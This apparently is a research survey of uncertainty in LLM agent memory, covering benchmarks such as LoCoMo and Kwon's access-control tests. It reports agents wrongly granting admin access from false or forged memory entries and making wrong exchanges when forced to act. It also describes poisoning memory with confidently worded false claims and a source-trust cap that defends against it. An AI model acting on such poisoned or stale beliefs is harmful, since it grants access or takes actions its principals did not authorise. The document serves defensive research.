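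*Belief Memory* tests the scores on 211 LoCoMo questions whose answer is a single conclusion. After BeliefMem received observations that included the evidence needed, the true conclusion had the highest score for 185 of the questions (87.68%). Scoring each candidate by how often it had appeared did worse. This result measures how well the system ranks rival answers to the same question, not how well calibrated its scores are. If all 211 leading candidates had reached the cap of 0.99, the system would have been overconfident by about 11 points and still got the same 87.68%. *Belief Memory* does not claim that the scores are calibrated, and the evidence strengths come from a language model's judgement rather than measured error rates.

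### The same benchmark without contradictions

Nous, which Singh (2026) built for experiments in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, follows probability theory more closely. It stores one distribution for each attribute, with probabilities that add up to 1. For example, the shop's agent might store 0.9 for Elm Street and 0.1 for Oak Avenue. When a message names one of $n$ possible values, Nous multiplies the probability of that value by a reliability $r$ and the probability of every other value by $(1-r)/(n-1)$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It also logs each change, so a person can trace how a belief changed.

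*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly divides the work between a language model and a formula to simulate people who hold opinions. The model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a remark supports one of two opposing views, and only a fixed Bayesian rule can then change the stored belief. When the simulated person speaks, the prompt describes the belief in words.

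In its basic form Nous used a reliability of 0.99 for every message, because the extraction step produced no information about which messages to trust. One mention of Oak Avenue then changes the odds from 9 to 1 for Elm Street to 11 to 1 against it:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.917.$$

With a constant that high, the update follows the latest message almost as closely as plain overwriting does. Singh tested this on three LoCoMo conversations with 385 questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The full system had an F1 of 36.77, and a version that put all probability on the newest value had 36.27. When another language model graded the answers, the simpler version scored higher, 72.46 to 69.62. Singh concluded that the Bayesian update had no effect on this benchmark, because most of its questions concern facts that somebody states once or that don't alternate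 between values.

Nous did benefit from a more ordinary feature, its list of every value it has ever recorded for an attribute. The list helps with questions such as what somebody has painted over the years. Without it, the graded score fell from 69.62 to 66.58, with most of the loss on questions that need facts from several sessions.

### Why the ablations disagree

The version of BeliefMem that stores one conclusion per attribute should perform much like Mem0, which also stores each fact without alternatives. Yet it scored 22.58 on LoCoMo, compared with Mem0's 35.20, and trailed Mem0 by 11 points on ALFWorld. The ablation probably removed something besides the probabilities.

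Keeping only the top conclusion probably discards true information. If a person mentions hiking in March and pottery in May, and BeliefMem files both under the same attribute, the one-conclusion version deletes one of her hobbies. It may also delete the history of what used to be true. The losses by question type fit this explanation. The one-conclusion version's score fell from 51.88 to 16.82 on questions about when things happened, but only from 48.41 to 40.93 on questions about a single fact from one session. When Singh removed the Bayesian update from Nous but kept its list of past values, its score barely fell.

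The version that shows every candidate but hides the scores is a cleaner test, because the text stays in memory. It lost 14 points on LoCoMo and 8 on ALFWorld, so the agent did use the scores, but it may not have read them as degrees of doubt. A candidate falls to 0.25 when a later message contradicts it, so an agent that sees one address at 0.25 and another at 0.7 can tell which is older. The labels "earlier" and "current" might have worked as well on a benchmark full of questions about time. Replacing the scores with such labels would help determine whether the probabilities themselves matter.

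LoCoMo is also unreliable for measuring small differences. Singh scored the same Nous answers in two ways and got an average of 32.45 by word overlap and 59.97 when a language model graded them. Singh also cites an audit by Penfield Labs, which found errors in about 6.4% of the reference answers and found that a commonly used grading model accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. The labels for question types are also inconsistent between papers. Singh reports that Nous beats A-MEM, another memory system, by 39 points on questions about time, where A-MEM scores 12.14. *Belief Memory* lists 12.14 as A-MEM's score on questions that need outside knowledge and 45.85 as its score on questions about time, so one of the two tables must have its columns mixed up. None of these problems affects Singh's comparison of Nous with and without the update, because both versions answered the same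 questions under the same labels.

### Letting the wording set the reliability

Singh then gave Nous a reliability rating for every statement, which it had lacked before. A language model assigned the ratings based on each statement's wording. Phrases such as "maybe" or "if I recall" lowered the rating, and "confirmed" or "actually" raised it. The model had no information about which statements were true. Its ratings averaged 0.95 for statements written to sound confident and 0.23 for hedged ones.

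For the test, Singh wrote 60 short scenarios in which a fact, such as somebody's employer, comes up several times. Some of the statements are false, and the system has to give the current value. In four of the five types of scenario, the wording was designed to be a good guide to the truth. In the fifth, the true value was hedged and a false one was stated confidently. The percentages below are the shares of answers that were correct.

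| Type of scenario | Nous with reliability | Newest value wins | Language model reads all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with noise | 100 | 42 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 100 | 25 | 83 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverted confidence | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Average of the first four | 100 | 67 | 90 |

Storing probabilities clearly beat overwriting here, although the same formula had made no difference on LoCoMo. Unlike LoCoMo, this test included contradictory statements with a usable signal about which to believe. The advantage over a model that reads everything is smaller. With about 12 scenarios of each type, the difference between 100 and 90 amounts to five scenarios, all in the first two rows. Averaged over all five types, the lead is 80 to 75.

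A second run with subtler phrases, such as "last I checked" and "don't quote me", gave nearly the same result, so the ratings didn't depend on a few stock words. But Singh wrote the scenarios, and they don't measure how often confident people are right in real conversations. Based on these scores, Nous would lose its lead over the model that reads everything if about 40% of cases were of the inverted type.

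Nous's formula also has a peculiar way of handling hedges. Take two possible addresses, with Oak Avenue at 0.2. The customer writes, "I think it might be Oak Avenue now", and the wording gets a reliability of 0.23. The new probability of Oak Avenue is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.23}{0.2 \times 0.23 + 0.8 \times 0.77} \approx 0.07.$$

The customer offered weak support for Oak Avenue, but her remark lowered the agent's belief in it. With two possible values, any reliability below 0.5 counts against what the speaker said. With $n$ values, the threshold is $1/n$, so the same remark would count slightly in favour of Oak Avenue if the system listed five addresses.

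The update would be correct if customers who hedge named the right one of two addresses only 23% of the time. This is a strange assumption, since random guessing would be right half the time. The scenarios didn't expose the problem because hedged statements in them were usually false, so a penalty for hedging could only help. It would be more natural to read 0.23 as the probability that the remark is informative, and to treat the remark as noise otherwise. The odds for Oak Avenue would then go up by a factor of $1.23/0.77 \approx 1.6$, and its probability would rise from 0.2 to about 0.29.

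Either way, the number describes the tone of a sentence. To turn it into a measure of reliability, someone would have to record how often statements in that tone prove true, which is the recalibration that Roush's principle requires.

### Capping trust by source

Anyone can write confidently, including a person who wants the agent to store something false. When Singh worded false claims in an authoritative style, the model rated their reliability at 0.96. A memory that relies on tone is therefore easy to mislead on purpose. Singh's answer is to give every channel a trust level and to use

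$$r = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content}),$$

where the first number is the trust in the channel and the second is the rating of the wording. A hedge can lower the reliability of a message from a trusted colleague, but no amount of confidence can raise a web page above the limit for web pages.

In simulations where a belief rested on four trusted observations, up to 50 false claims from a channel with a trust level of 0.2 never overturned it. They always did when new claims simply overwrote old ones. The protection holds for trust levels up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. When a belief has two possible values, a claim at 0.5 has no effect, and a claim below 0.5 counts as evidence against itself, so repeating it makes it less probable. At 0.55, each claim multiplies the odds in its favor by 1.22. Fifty such claims multiply the odds by more than 20,000, which outweighs the factor of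 6,561 from four observations at 0.9.

Low trust in a channel also leads the agent to reject true information from it. Suppose a public web page correctly reports that API X is working again, and the agent trusts such pages at 0.3. If the agent previously put the probability that API X works at 0.2, reading the report lowers it to about 0.1. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel trusted at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios.

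Treating low trust as weak support, as in the gentler reading of hedges, would avoid this, but the flood of false claims would then succeed. At a trust level of 0.2, each claim would multiply the odds by 1.5, so about 30 of them would outweigh four claims from a source trusted at 0.9. A system could avoid both problems by counting repeated claims from one source only once, but it would need information about which claims share a source, as BeliefMem's noisy-OR rule also did.

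Tracing sources is also the difficult part of Singh's design. If a false claim reaches the agent through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's trust level, the protection disappears. To prevent this, the system would have to trace each claim back to its origin, a requirement Singh describes without building a general solution. The experiments used preset trust levels, so a shop that wanted to use the rule would have to decide for itself how far to trust an email, a web form and its own old notes.

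### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

A system can also estimate uncertainty from the evidence, without asking a model how sure it is. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) does this for a robot that remembers the objects it passes. A model captions each object from a camera image, and memory systems usually store that caption as fact, even if the object was far away or half hidden. The paper's system, UQ-DAAAM, gets captions from three views and measures how much the captions differ.

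The system turns each caption into an embedding and computes the volume that the three embeddings span. With only two captions of equal quality, the squared volume is $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between them. Captions with a similarity of 0.95 give about 0.1, and captions with a similarity of 0.5 give 0.75. The system gives more weight to captions that the model wrote with low token probabilities, then takes the logarithm of the squared volume as the score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot uses up to two more images of the object, choosing those where the object is large and central. A language model then merges the captions. Where the first views disagree and the robot finds no better view, the model writes something like "white or gray".

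On questions about what a robot had seen over as much as 1.64 km of travel, accuracy rose from 0.711 to 0.761. Giving the same number of extra captions to random objects raised it only to 0.716, so most of the gain came from aiming them at doubtful objects. The written hedges helped less, since a version that kept only the single best caption still reached 0.754. The average error in locating objects fell overall, but on the longest sequences it grew from 53 to 59 metres.

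After the extra views, 92.3% of the doubtful objects fell below the threshold. This result uses the same score that identified them as doubtful, and that score measures only agreement among captions. Three captions can agree that a van is white because it is white or because the light makes every grey van look white. The formula also lowers the score whenever the model writes an extra caption with full confidence and it overlaps at all with the earlier ones, so some of the improvement may come simply from having more captions. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the extra views were useful.

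Lu and Li (2025), in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents*, used disagreement over time in an earlier system for remembering what people like. For each item it stores scores for positive, negative and neutral feeling, and updates them by a weighted average:

$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{W\,C_{\text{old}} + S\,C_{\text{obs}}}{W + S}.$$

Here $W$ is the weight of past evidence and $S$ is the strength of the new remark. If a customer's positive score for coffee is 0.9 with a weight of 9, a remark of strength 1 about one bad cup lowers the score to 0.81. BeliefMem would make a much larger change if it treated the remark as a contradiction.

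Lu and Li's system measures its doubt by entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero when all the weight is on one feeling (positive, negative or neutral) and about 1.58 when the three are equal. The system is designed to keep total entropy low, and it discards new evidence with an entropy above 1.4. But this measure doesn't distinguish a mixed attitude from an uncertain belief. A person who is 50% positive, 30% negative and 20% neutral about coffee has an entropy of 1.49, yet the agent could be quite sure that the person has mixed feelings. A single enthusiastic remark can have an entropy near zero, although one remark is weak evidence. Because the system discards mixed evidence, it will look more certain than it should.

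### Beliefs about places nobody has checked

All these systems start from something the agent has observed, but Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, studied beliefs about things the agent hasn't observed. In ALFWorld, an egg may be in any of a dozen places, and the agent finds out only by looking. Their program keeps a probability for each place. If there are ten possible places, each starts at 0.1, and after the agent searches four without finding the egg, the other six each have a probability of 1/6. The agent can ask the program where the egg might be.

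They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three text games, and the results help separate the effects of components that the LoCoMo ablations combined. In two of the games, Llama and Qwen also played with a program that recorded everything they had seen but could report only that a missing object had not been observed yet. That helped in some cases, but access to beliefs helped consistently more. The agents therefore benefited from seeing the open possibilities as well as a complete record of the past.

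In the other comparison, Kumar and colleagues tested whether adding probabilities to a list of possibilities helps agents. They changed ALFWorld so that each type of object was more likely to be in some places than others. One group of agents got the possible places with their probabilities, and another got the same places in random order without numbers. Both groups solved about as many tasks within the limit, but the agents with probabilities solved them sooner. An example with five places illustrates the size of the expected effect. Under the distribution used in the experiment, the probabilities would be about 0.50, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07. Searching from the most to the least likely place would take about two attempts on average, compared with three in random order.

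Sonnet gained little in the two easier games, where it solved most tasks anyway, and much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the squares in its field of view. The gains may be hard to reproduce outside games. Kumar and colleagues wrote the beliefs by hand from the rules of each game, so the probabilities were correct from the start, whereas a shop's agent would have to get its probabilities from a less reliable source. Part of the benefit also came from knowledge of the rules. In one task, the program ruled out places where the game never puts an egg, which spared Sonnet a long search through shelves and drawers. The experiment shows that agents can use accurate probabilities when they have them.

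*Memory as Belief* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much a stored experience will help in a given context and revises the estimate after the agent has used the experience in its reasoning. This estimate is closer to a retrieved entry's relevance score than to the probability that the entry is true.

### Keeping unsettled readings out of the profile

*Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) represents doubt without probabilities. In its example, a reader who loves fantasy gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. She may be tired of fantasy, or she may not care for drawing guides. An ordinary system would have to pick one explanation or ignore the rating. The paper's system writes the open question into a Buffer, along with the evidence on each side and what would settle it. Only conclusions with enough support go into the Profile, a short text that another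 model uses to predict what the reader will like. A third component, the Rulebook, holds rules for how much evidence each user's profile needs.

Waiting makes sense because such signals are often misleading. In the Amazon book data that Kim and colleagues used, 6.3% of ratings were low ratings in a genre the user normally rated highly. After 64% of these, the user gave the genre four or more stars again within ten interactions. The figure after a high rating was 78%, so an unexpected low rating is only weak evidence of a change in taste.

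The full system, built on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, predicted star ratings for books with an average error of 0.580, against 0.590 for a version without the Buffer. The difference was larger in the five interactions after an ambiguous signal, 0.687 against 0.719. On another measure, which gives more weight to large errors, the version without the Buffer did slightly better. On a movie-tagging task, the Buffer raised accuracy from 48.6% to 53.1%. Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences as small as the 0.010 in average rating error may be due to chance in training.

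On the book data, the system placed 942 hypotheses in the Buffer and moved only 21 directly into the Profile, though it cited others as evidence when it edited the Profile. At the end of the users' histories, 739 were still unresolved. The model that makes the predictions isn't given the hypotheses in the Buffer. This keeps a premature guess from influencing its output, but it also means that the model can't distinguish an unsettled preference from one the system has no hypothesis about. A shop's agent built this way would keep using the Elm Street address while the possibility that the customer had moved stayed in the Buffer, and it would have no reason to ask her.

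## Controlled experiments on how doubt is lost in writing and reading

Most memory systems have neither a Buffer nor a field for probabilities, so a customer's doubt can reach the agent's later decisions only as words, such as "probably" or "for now". One language model may drop those words when it rewrites the conversation into entries, and another may ignore them when it reads the entries to make a decision. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested both steps.

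The main task is access control. The four clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. For each request, the agent can grant access, deny it, or escalate if it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. Alice, a fictional employee, is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin. Because Kwon set the true clearance in advance, a program could score every decision without using another model as a judge.

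Five models made the decisions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. All ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give the same output for the same input. The rates come from a single-author preprint and are exact counts over a fixed list of invented requests, not estimates of how often deployed agents make such mistakes.

### A promotion that someone reversed

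The agent can make mistakes even without an attacker. Kwon wrote work sessions in which someone mentions early on that Alice has become an admin, and the conversation then moves to other things. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned each session into entries, and an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 then handled requests from Alice.

In some sessions, somebody later mentioned that Alice had lost the promotion. Both products recorded the change, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. In the others, the reversal happened in a conversation that the memory system never received. Both products still listed Alice as an admin in all four sessions, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

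This is a stale belief of the same kind as the Elm Street address. The memory systems handled the evidence they had correctly, and a word-for-word transcript would have been just as out of date. But they could have kept some sign that the entry might expire. Mem0's entry did include a date ("Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026"), so an agent that knows today's date could work out that it is old. Kwon's argument that the entries had no trace of their age therefore isn't quite right for Mem0. LangMem's entry kept the phrase "last week", which becomes misleading as soon as a week has passed.

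### What the writing step removes

In another test, Kwon gave each memory system one remark about Alice's promotion and looked at what it stored. Mem0 and LangMem rewrote the remark as an unqualified fact in every trial, while a control system that saves messages word for word never did.

Kwon describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but the test shows less than that. The remarks were casual but not doubtful, for example "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." An entry counted as rewritten if it didn't mention who had made the claim. The control system puts "user:" in front of every message, which the scoring program counted as a mention, so it could only score zero. The perfect split between the products therefore shows that they drop provenance. Kwon also tried four different models for writing Mem0's entries. With each model, four or five of the five entries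 had no marker of uncertainty, but the original remarks had none either.

Two smaller tests used remarks with real hedges. Zep, a memory service that keeps facts in a network and revises them as they change, never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact for any of 12 invented people. When the remark began "rumor has it", Zep stored it as a flat fact for 11 of the 12, and when the remark named a source, it dropped the attribution for all 12. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) later ran eight hedged pieces of hearsay through an unmodified copy of Mem0. A program that compares each entry with its source flagged five for lost hedges. The program misses some losses and raises some false alarms, so five is a rough count, but it suggests Mem0 often loses hedges and sometimes keeps them.

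How often lost doubt explains a bad entry depends on what the agent reads. Kwon examined why some entries in a blind-labelled set were bad. In conversations full of hearsay, 55% of the bad entries had lost a hedge or attribution. In business email, only 7% had (2 of 29), and the other 27 contained something invented or inferred that wasn't in the email. A shop whose agent mostly reads order emails might gain more from catching invented details than from preserving hedges.

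Lost hedges are hard to detect automatically. A word list can cover nearly every way to write "not" in English, but there are too many ways to express doubt to list them all. When Kwon added forty phrases to the program's list, it caught 92% of the hedged and attributed examples from which the phrases came, up from 25%, but only 14% of similar new examples. A language model asked whether a sentence contained a hedge found 79% of hedges, compared with 62% for the word list on the same sentences.

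It may be easier to prevent the loss when the entry is written. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon told the model that writes entries to keep any hedge or attribution and never to make a tentative claim more certain. The model still dropped some hedges, but on hedged hearsay the agent's wrong grants fell from 45% to 10% and its escalations rose from 35% to 70%. When the original statement was confident, the entry stayed confident and the agent still acted on it. The test used Kwon's own extraction prompt, not a finished memory product.

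A retrieval system that ranks entries by embedding similarity will treat the doubtful and confident versions of a claim almost alike, so it won't make up for a lost hedge or make much use of one that survives. Kwon found that the embedding of "Alice is probably an admin" had a similarity of 0.91 to that of the same claim without "probably", about the same as a confident paraphrase (0.90).

### Written forms that survive compression

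A system that records doubt may still lose it when it shortens its notes to save space. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the form in which doubt is written affects whether it survives. Each of 60 invented claims had two versions with the same source and degree of certainty. One version gave the source and certainty in parentheses after the claim, and the other gave them on their own labelled lines, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones, into 25 words in one condition and 12 in another. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the claim appeared as established fact, as qualified, or not at all.

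When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the compressing, doubt survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled lines and 14.4% with parentheses. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them, and found almost the same difference with Haiku, 28.6% against 13.1%.

At 25 words with parentheses, Haiku dropped 52% of the doubtful claims, kept 21% with their doubt and kept 28% as bare facts. With labelled lines at the same length, it dropped 45%, kept 44% with their doubt and kept 11% as bare facts. Among the claims it kept, the share that had lost their doubt fell from more than half to about a fifth. Dropping a doubtful claim is usually safer than keeping it as a bare fact, because the agent can then notice that it doesn't know.

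It is less clear why labels help. Kwon tried six ways of writing the same information. Labels helped the doubt survive on both models, but extra length helped on neither. Writing the doubt as a full sentence helped a lot on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet. The labelled form did badly when sources disagreed, because a single line for the source has to hold both. In the shop's case, an entry might need to record that the customer gave Elm Street and the courier gave Oak Avenue.

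The effect is small when the system has more room. Kwon's first attempt, which used ten claims, all about office work, showed no apparent effect. Several of the other experiments here used a dozen scenarios or fewer, so their results may also be misleading.

### How agents respond to a hedge

To test the reading step alone, Kwon skipped the memory system and put the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's prompt, worded in seven ways. The table gives the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted. An agent that accepts the claim as true scores 0.81 on these requests, which is why that number recurs.

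| Wording of the entry | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, stated by a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably an admin" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
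| A user thinks so | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hedges made a large difference, and the source made hardly any. Only Haiku became clearly more cautious when the claim came from an unnamed user. Kwon concludes that agents act on how confidently a claim is worded, whatever its source. The evidence supports this for claims from a user. It is less informative about the forged "system of record" because the plain claim already produced as many wrong grants as it could, so an agent that trusted official records more than users could not have made more.

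To test the simpler explanation that the models tend to approve requests, Kwon reversed the error, so that Alice was really an admin but the entry listed her as a viewer. When the entry was confident, three models refused all her legitimate requests, so they were following the entry whether it overstated or understated her access. When the entry was hedged, Sonnet and Llama escalated, while GPT-4o-mini still refused.

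Hedges also varied in how well they worked. Across ten wordings, "probably", "may" and "might" reduced wrong grants the most, to rates between 0 and 0.13 depending on the model. Hearsay reduced them least, and "Alice is reportedly an admin" had no effect on four of the five models. Some phrases worked on some models but not others. For example, "I heard" reduced Sonnet's wrong grants to zero but left Llama's as high as for a flat claim. The newer GPT-5.4 was the most consistent, granting at most 5% of requests with any type of hedge.

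The models' written reasons suggest that "reportedly" fails in two ways. GPT-4o-mini and Llama mentioned the hedge in none of their 19 grants and treated Alice as an admin. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of its 19 grants but still approved the request. A model's stated reasons may not match how it reached the decision, but they suggest that a developer might help the first two models by wording the doubt more plainly, whereas Sonnet would need a stricter rule about when to act on the doubt.

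In the budget task, the agent approves expenses against a remaining budget that is recorded too high. The source again made no difference, and the hedges had less effect than in the access control task. "Probably" had stopped Sonnet completely in that task, but here it barely changed Sonnet's decisions and didn't change those of GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

Every claim in these tests was false, so more caution always gave a better score. The tests are therefore good for measuring whether wording affects decisions, but they can't measure whether the agents' caution matches how often hedged claims are true. Singh's Nous had the same limitation when it used hedges to set reliability.

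Agents also don't always follow a confident entry. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that could use tools as well as memory. On the hardest tasks, the agents retrieved the correct, most recent value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. Kwon's agents had no other source of information, so an entry probably influenced them more than it would in many real tasks.

### Labels, instructions to distrust and a second source

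A developer who doesn't trust the memory system might add a warning to each entry. Kwon tested two warnings. The passive label described the entry as recorded earlier and unverified, while the active instruction called it unreliable and told the agent to escalate if the decision depended on it. With neither warning, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests when the entry was false and escalated none when it was true. The table shows the results for each warning.

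| Model | Wrong grants on a false entry: label | Wrong grants on a false entry: instruction | Needless escalations on a true entry: label | Needless escalations on a true entry: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

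The label did not reduce wrong grants on two models and reduced them only slightly on a third. The instruction prevented every wrong grant, but only because the agents stopped deciding. It told them to escalate whenever the decision depended on the entry, which meant always escalating because the entry was the only information about Alice's clearance.

Neither warning could have done much better, because Kwon attached the same warning to true and false entries. Like the admission in Makinson's preface, it gave the agent no way to tell them apart. Putting a label mainly on false entries would be a fairer test of whether agents can use one.

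Kwon attributes the label's weakness to its position, because the agent can ignore a note beside a confident claim more easily than doubt inside the claim. This fits many of the results, but not all. In the budget task, GPT-4o-mini kept approving expenses when a label described the figure as "never reconciled". In another experiment on the same task, a very similar phrase stopped it from approving any over-budget expense. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

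Doubt survived compression best on a separate labelled line, but agents ignored separate labels more often than other expressions of doubt when they made decisions. If Kwon is right about position, developers face a trade-off between preserving doubt and getting agents to act on it. The compression experiment asked a model only whether a claim was qualified, which is easier than acting on the qualification. A system could store doubt in labelled lines and turn it into a tentative sentence just before the agent reads it, though none of these experiments tried that.

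Giving the models a second source worked far better than any warning. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, and told them to check the memory against it. All three made the right decision on all 30 requests, with no escalations. They also granted legitimate requests when the directory and the memory agreed. According to Kwon, agents followed the directory even when the memory entry had no warning.

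Kwon made the directory correct and told the agents it was authoritative, so they didn't have to work out which source to believe. A real directory can be out of date too, and its mistake may come from the same source as the memory's. The experiment shows that agents can use a reliable second source when they have one, but it doesn't show when checking is worthwhile.

### A wrong conclusion compared with no memory

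When nobody has a second source, a person may still be able to tell the agent that something is wrong. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), an earlier paper, reports that whether this helps depends on what the memory kept. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at \$4 and 9 pens at \$2, for a total of \$46. Somebody tells the model that the pens cost \$27 in all, so it calculates \$55 instead. A new session then starts with only a short note from the first, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for a recheck.

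If the note contains only the total of \$55, no model can work out the right answer, because the prices are gone. The best response is that the answer can't be determined, which Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 both gave every time when the note was empty. When the note contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, even though the user had just pointed out the error. All of Grok's wrong answers repeated the old total.

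The paper's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, holds for four of the eight models Kwon tested. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either the lossy note or the empty one. They could decline only because they were answering in free text. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, these four gave the stale total from the lossy note in 72% to 100% of cases. With an empty note they also had to give a number, but it never matched the stale total.

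The same thing happened with actions. Kwon adapted 12 product exchanges from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, and gave each agent a note that was missing details of what the customer wanted. When the agent could transfer the case to a person, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always did. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made a wrong exchange in 79% of cases and Opus did in 4%. An agent may have doubts that its software gives it no way to express. For example, if the shop's order form requires an address and has no option to ask the customer, the agent may enter Elm Street even though it is unsure.

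Keeping the evidence solved most of the problem. When the note included the prices but not the total, both Llama and Grok recovered the right answer in at least 99% of the arithmetic cases, with no more text than before. Those notes came from Kwon's templates. When a model wrote them from the conversation, recovery ranged from 49% to 88%, depending on the task and on which model read the note. The method also needs evidence short enough to store, and it works because a total can be recalculated from prices. A customer's address can't be recalculated, but keeping her original sentence, "I'm at 14 Elm Street for now", would still let a later reader see that she had expected to move.

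### Seeing one's own earlier answer

An agent's memory also contains its own conclusions, such as "API X failed". If a model is more confident of a claim because it made the claim itself, rereading its notes will strengthen its errors without new evidence. In a related experiment without a memory store, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. Each model then answered again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In most conditions it also received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy.

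Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see that answer and in 13.1% when it could. When it got no advice, seeing its first answer kept it from ever changing it, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, although it had learned nothing new since giving that answer.

Simple copying doesn't explain this effect. In a task about which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time. In a different test, they told the model that the visible answer came from another model. The effect disappeared, and the model changed its mind equally often whether or not the answer was visible.

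This result may be compatible with Kwon's finding that the source hardly matters, because an agent might treat all outside sources alike and still favour its own work. Kwon compared claims from users with claims from official records and never attributed a claim to the agent itself. Kwon's agents also knew nothing about Alice beyond the entry, whereas Gemma could work out the latitude again.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to stored beliefs. In the experiment, the answer appeared as the model's own turn in the same conversation. A retrieved entry usually appears as a statement of fact with no author, which may make it more like the answer attributed to another model. If so, a developer might reduce the bias by omitting a note's author, although a person tracing an error would need that information. Kumaran and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but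 all of these models are now old.

Their other main result is that Gemma overreacted to disagreement when it couldn't see its first answer. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to about 63%. Disagreement lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 37%. Agreement changed its confidence by roughly the right amount. An agent with this bias would give up correct beliefs too easily when a customer or another program contradicts them. It would still do well in Kwon's tests with the directory, because the contradicting source there was always right.

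### Beliefs that shift with the surrounding text

Context other than criticism can also change a model's stated positions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues, then asked again after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, or a long period of reading or web research. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a ten-round debate. Reading changed fewer positions, at most 27.2% (Grok 4 on political questions). After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its positions, and no model changed more than 10.8%.

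Some answers would have changed without any research or debate. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, Gemma gave a different answer roughly one time in eight when it saw neither advice nor its first answer, judging by the averages they report. Most of the shifts after research are smaller than that, though the models and questions are too different for a direct comparison. The shifts after debate are much larger and harder to explain by chance.

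Geng and colleagues also tested actions by giving models tools whose use implied a position. After debate, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated views did. After research, its choices shifted more often than its stated views, in 9.9% of cases compared with 1.7%. Asking an agent whether it has changed its mind may therefore miss changes in what it does.

In the test most relevant to an agent with a memory, researchers hid the sentences closest in meaning to each question. If a few statements had caused the shift, hiding them should have reduced it. With conservative texts, Grok 4's stated views still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases, even with 200 sentences hidden. With progressive texts, the figure varied between 53% and 83% with no steady pattern. The similarity measure may have missed some of the sentences that mattered, and the test covered only ten questions.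 But if the general drift of a text can change a model's stated views, a person who checks individual entries for errors may not find the cause.

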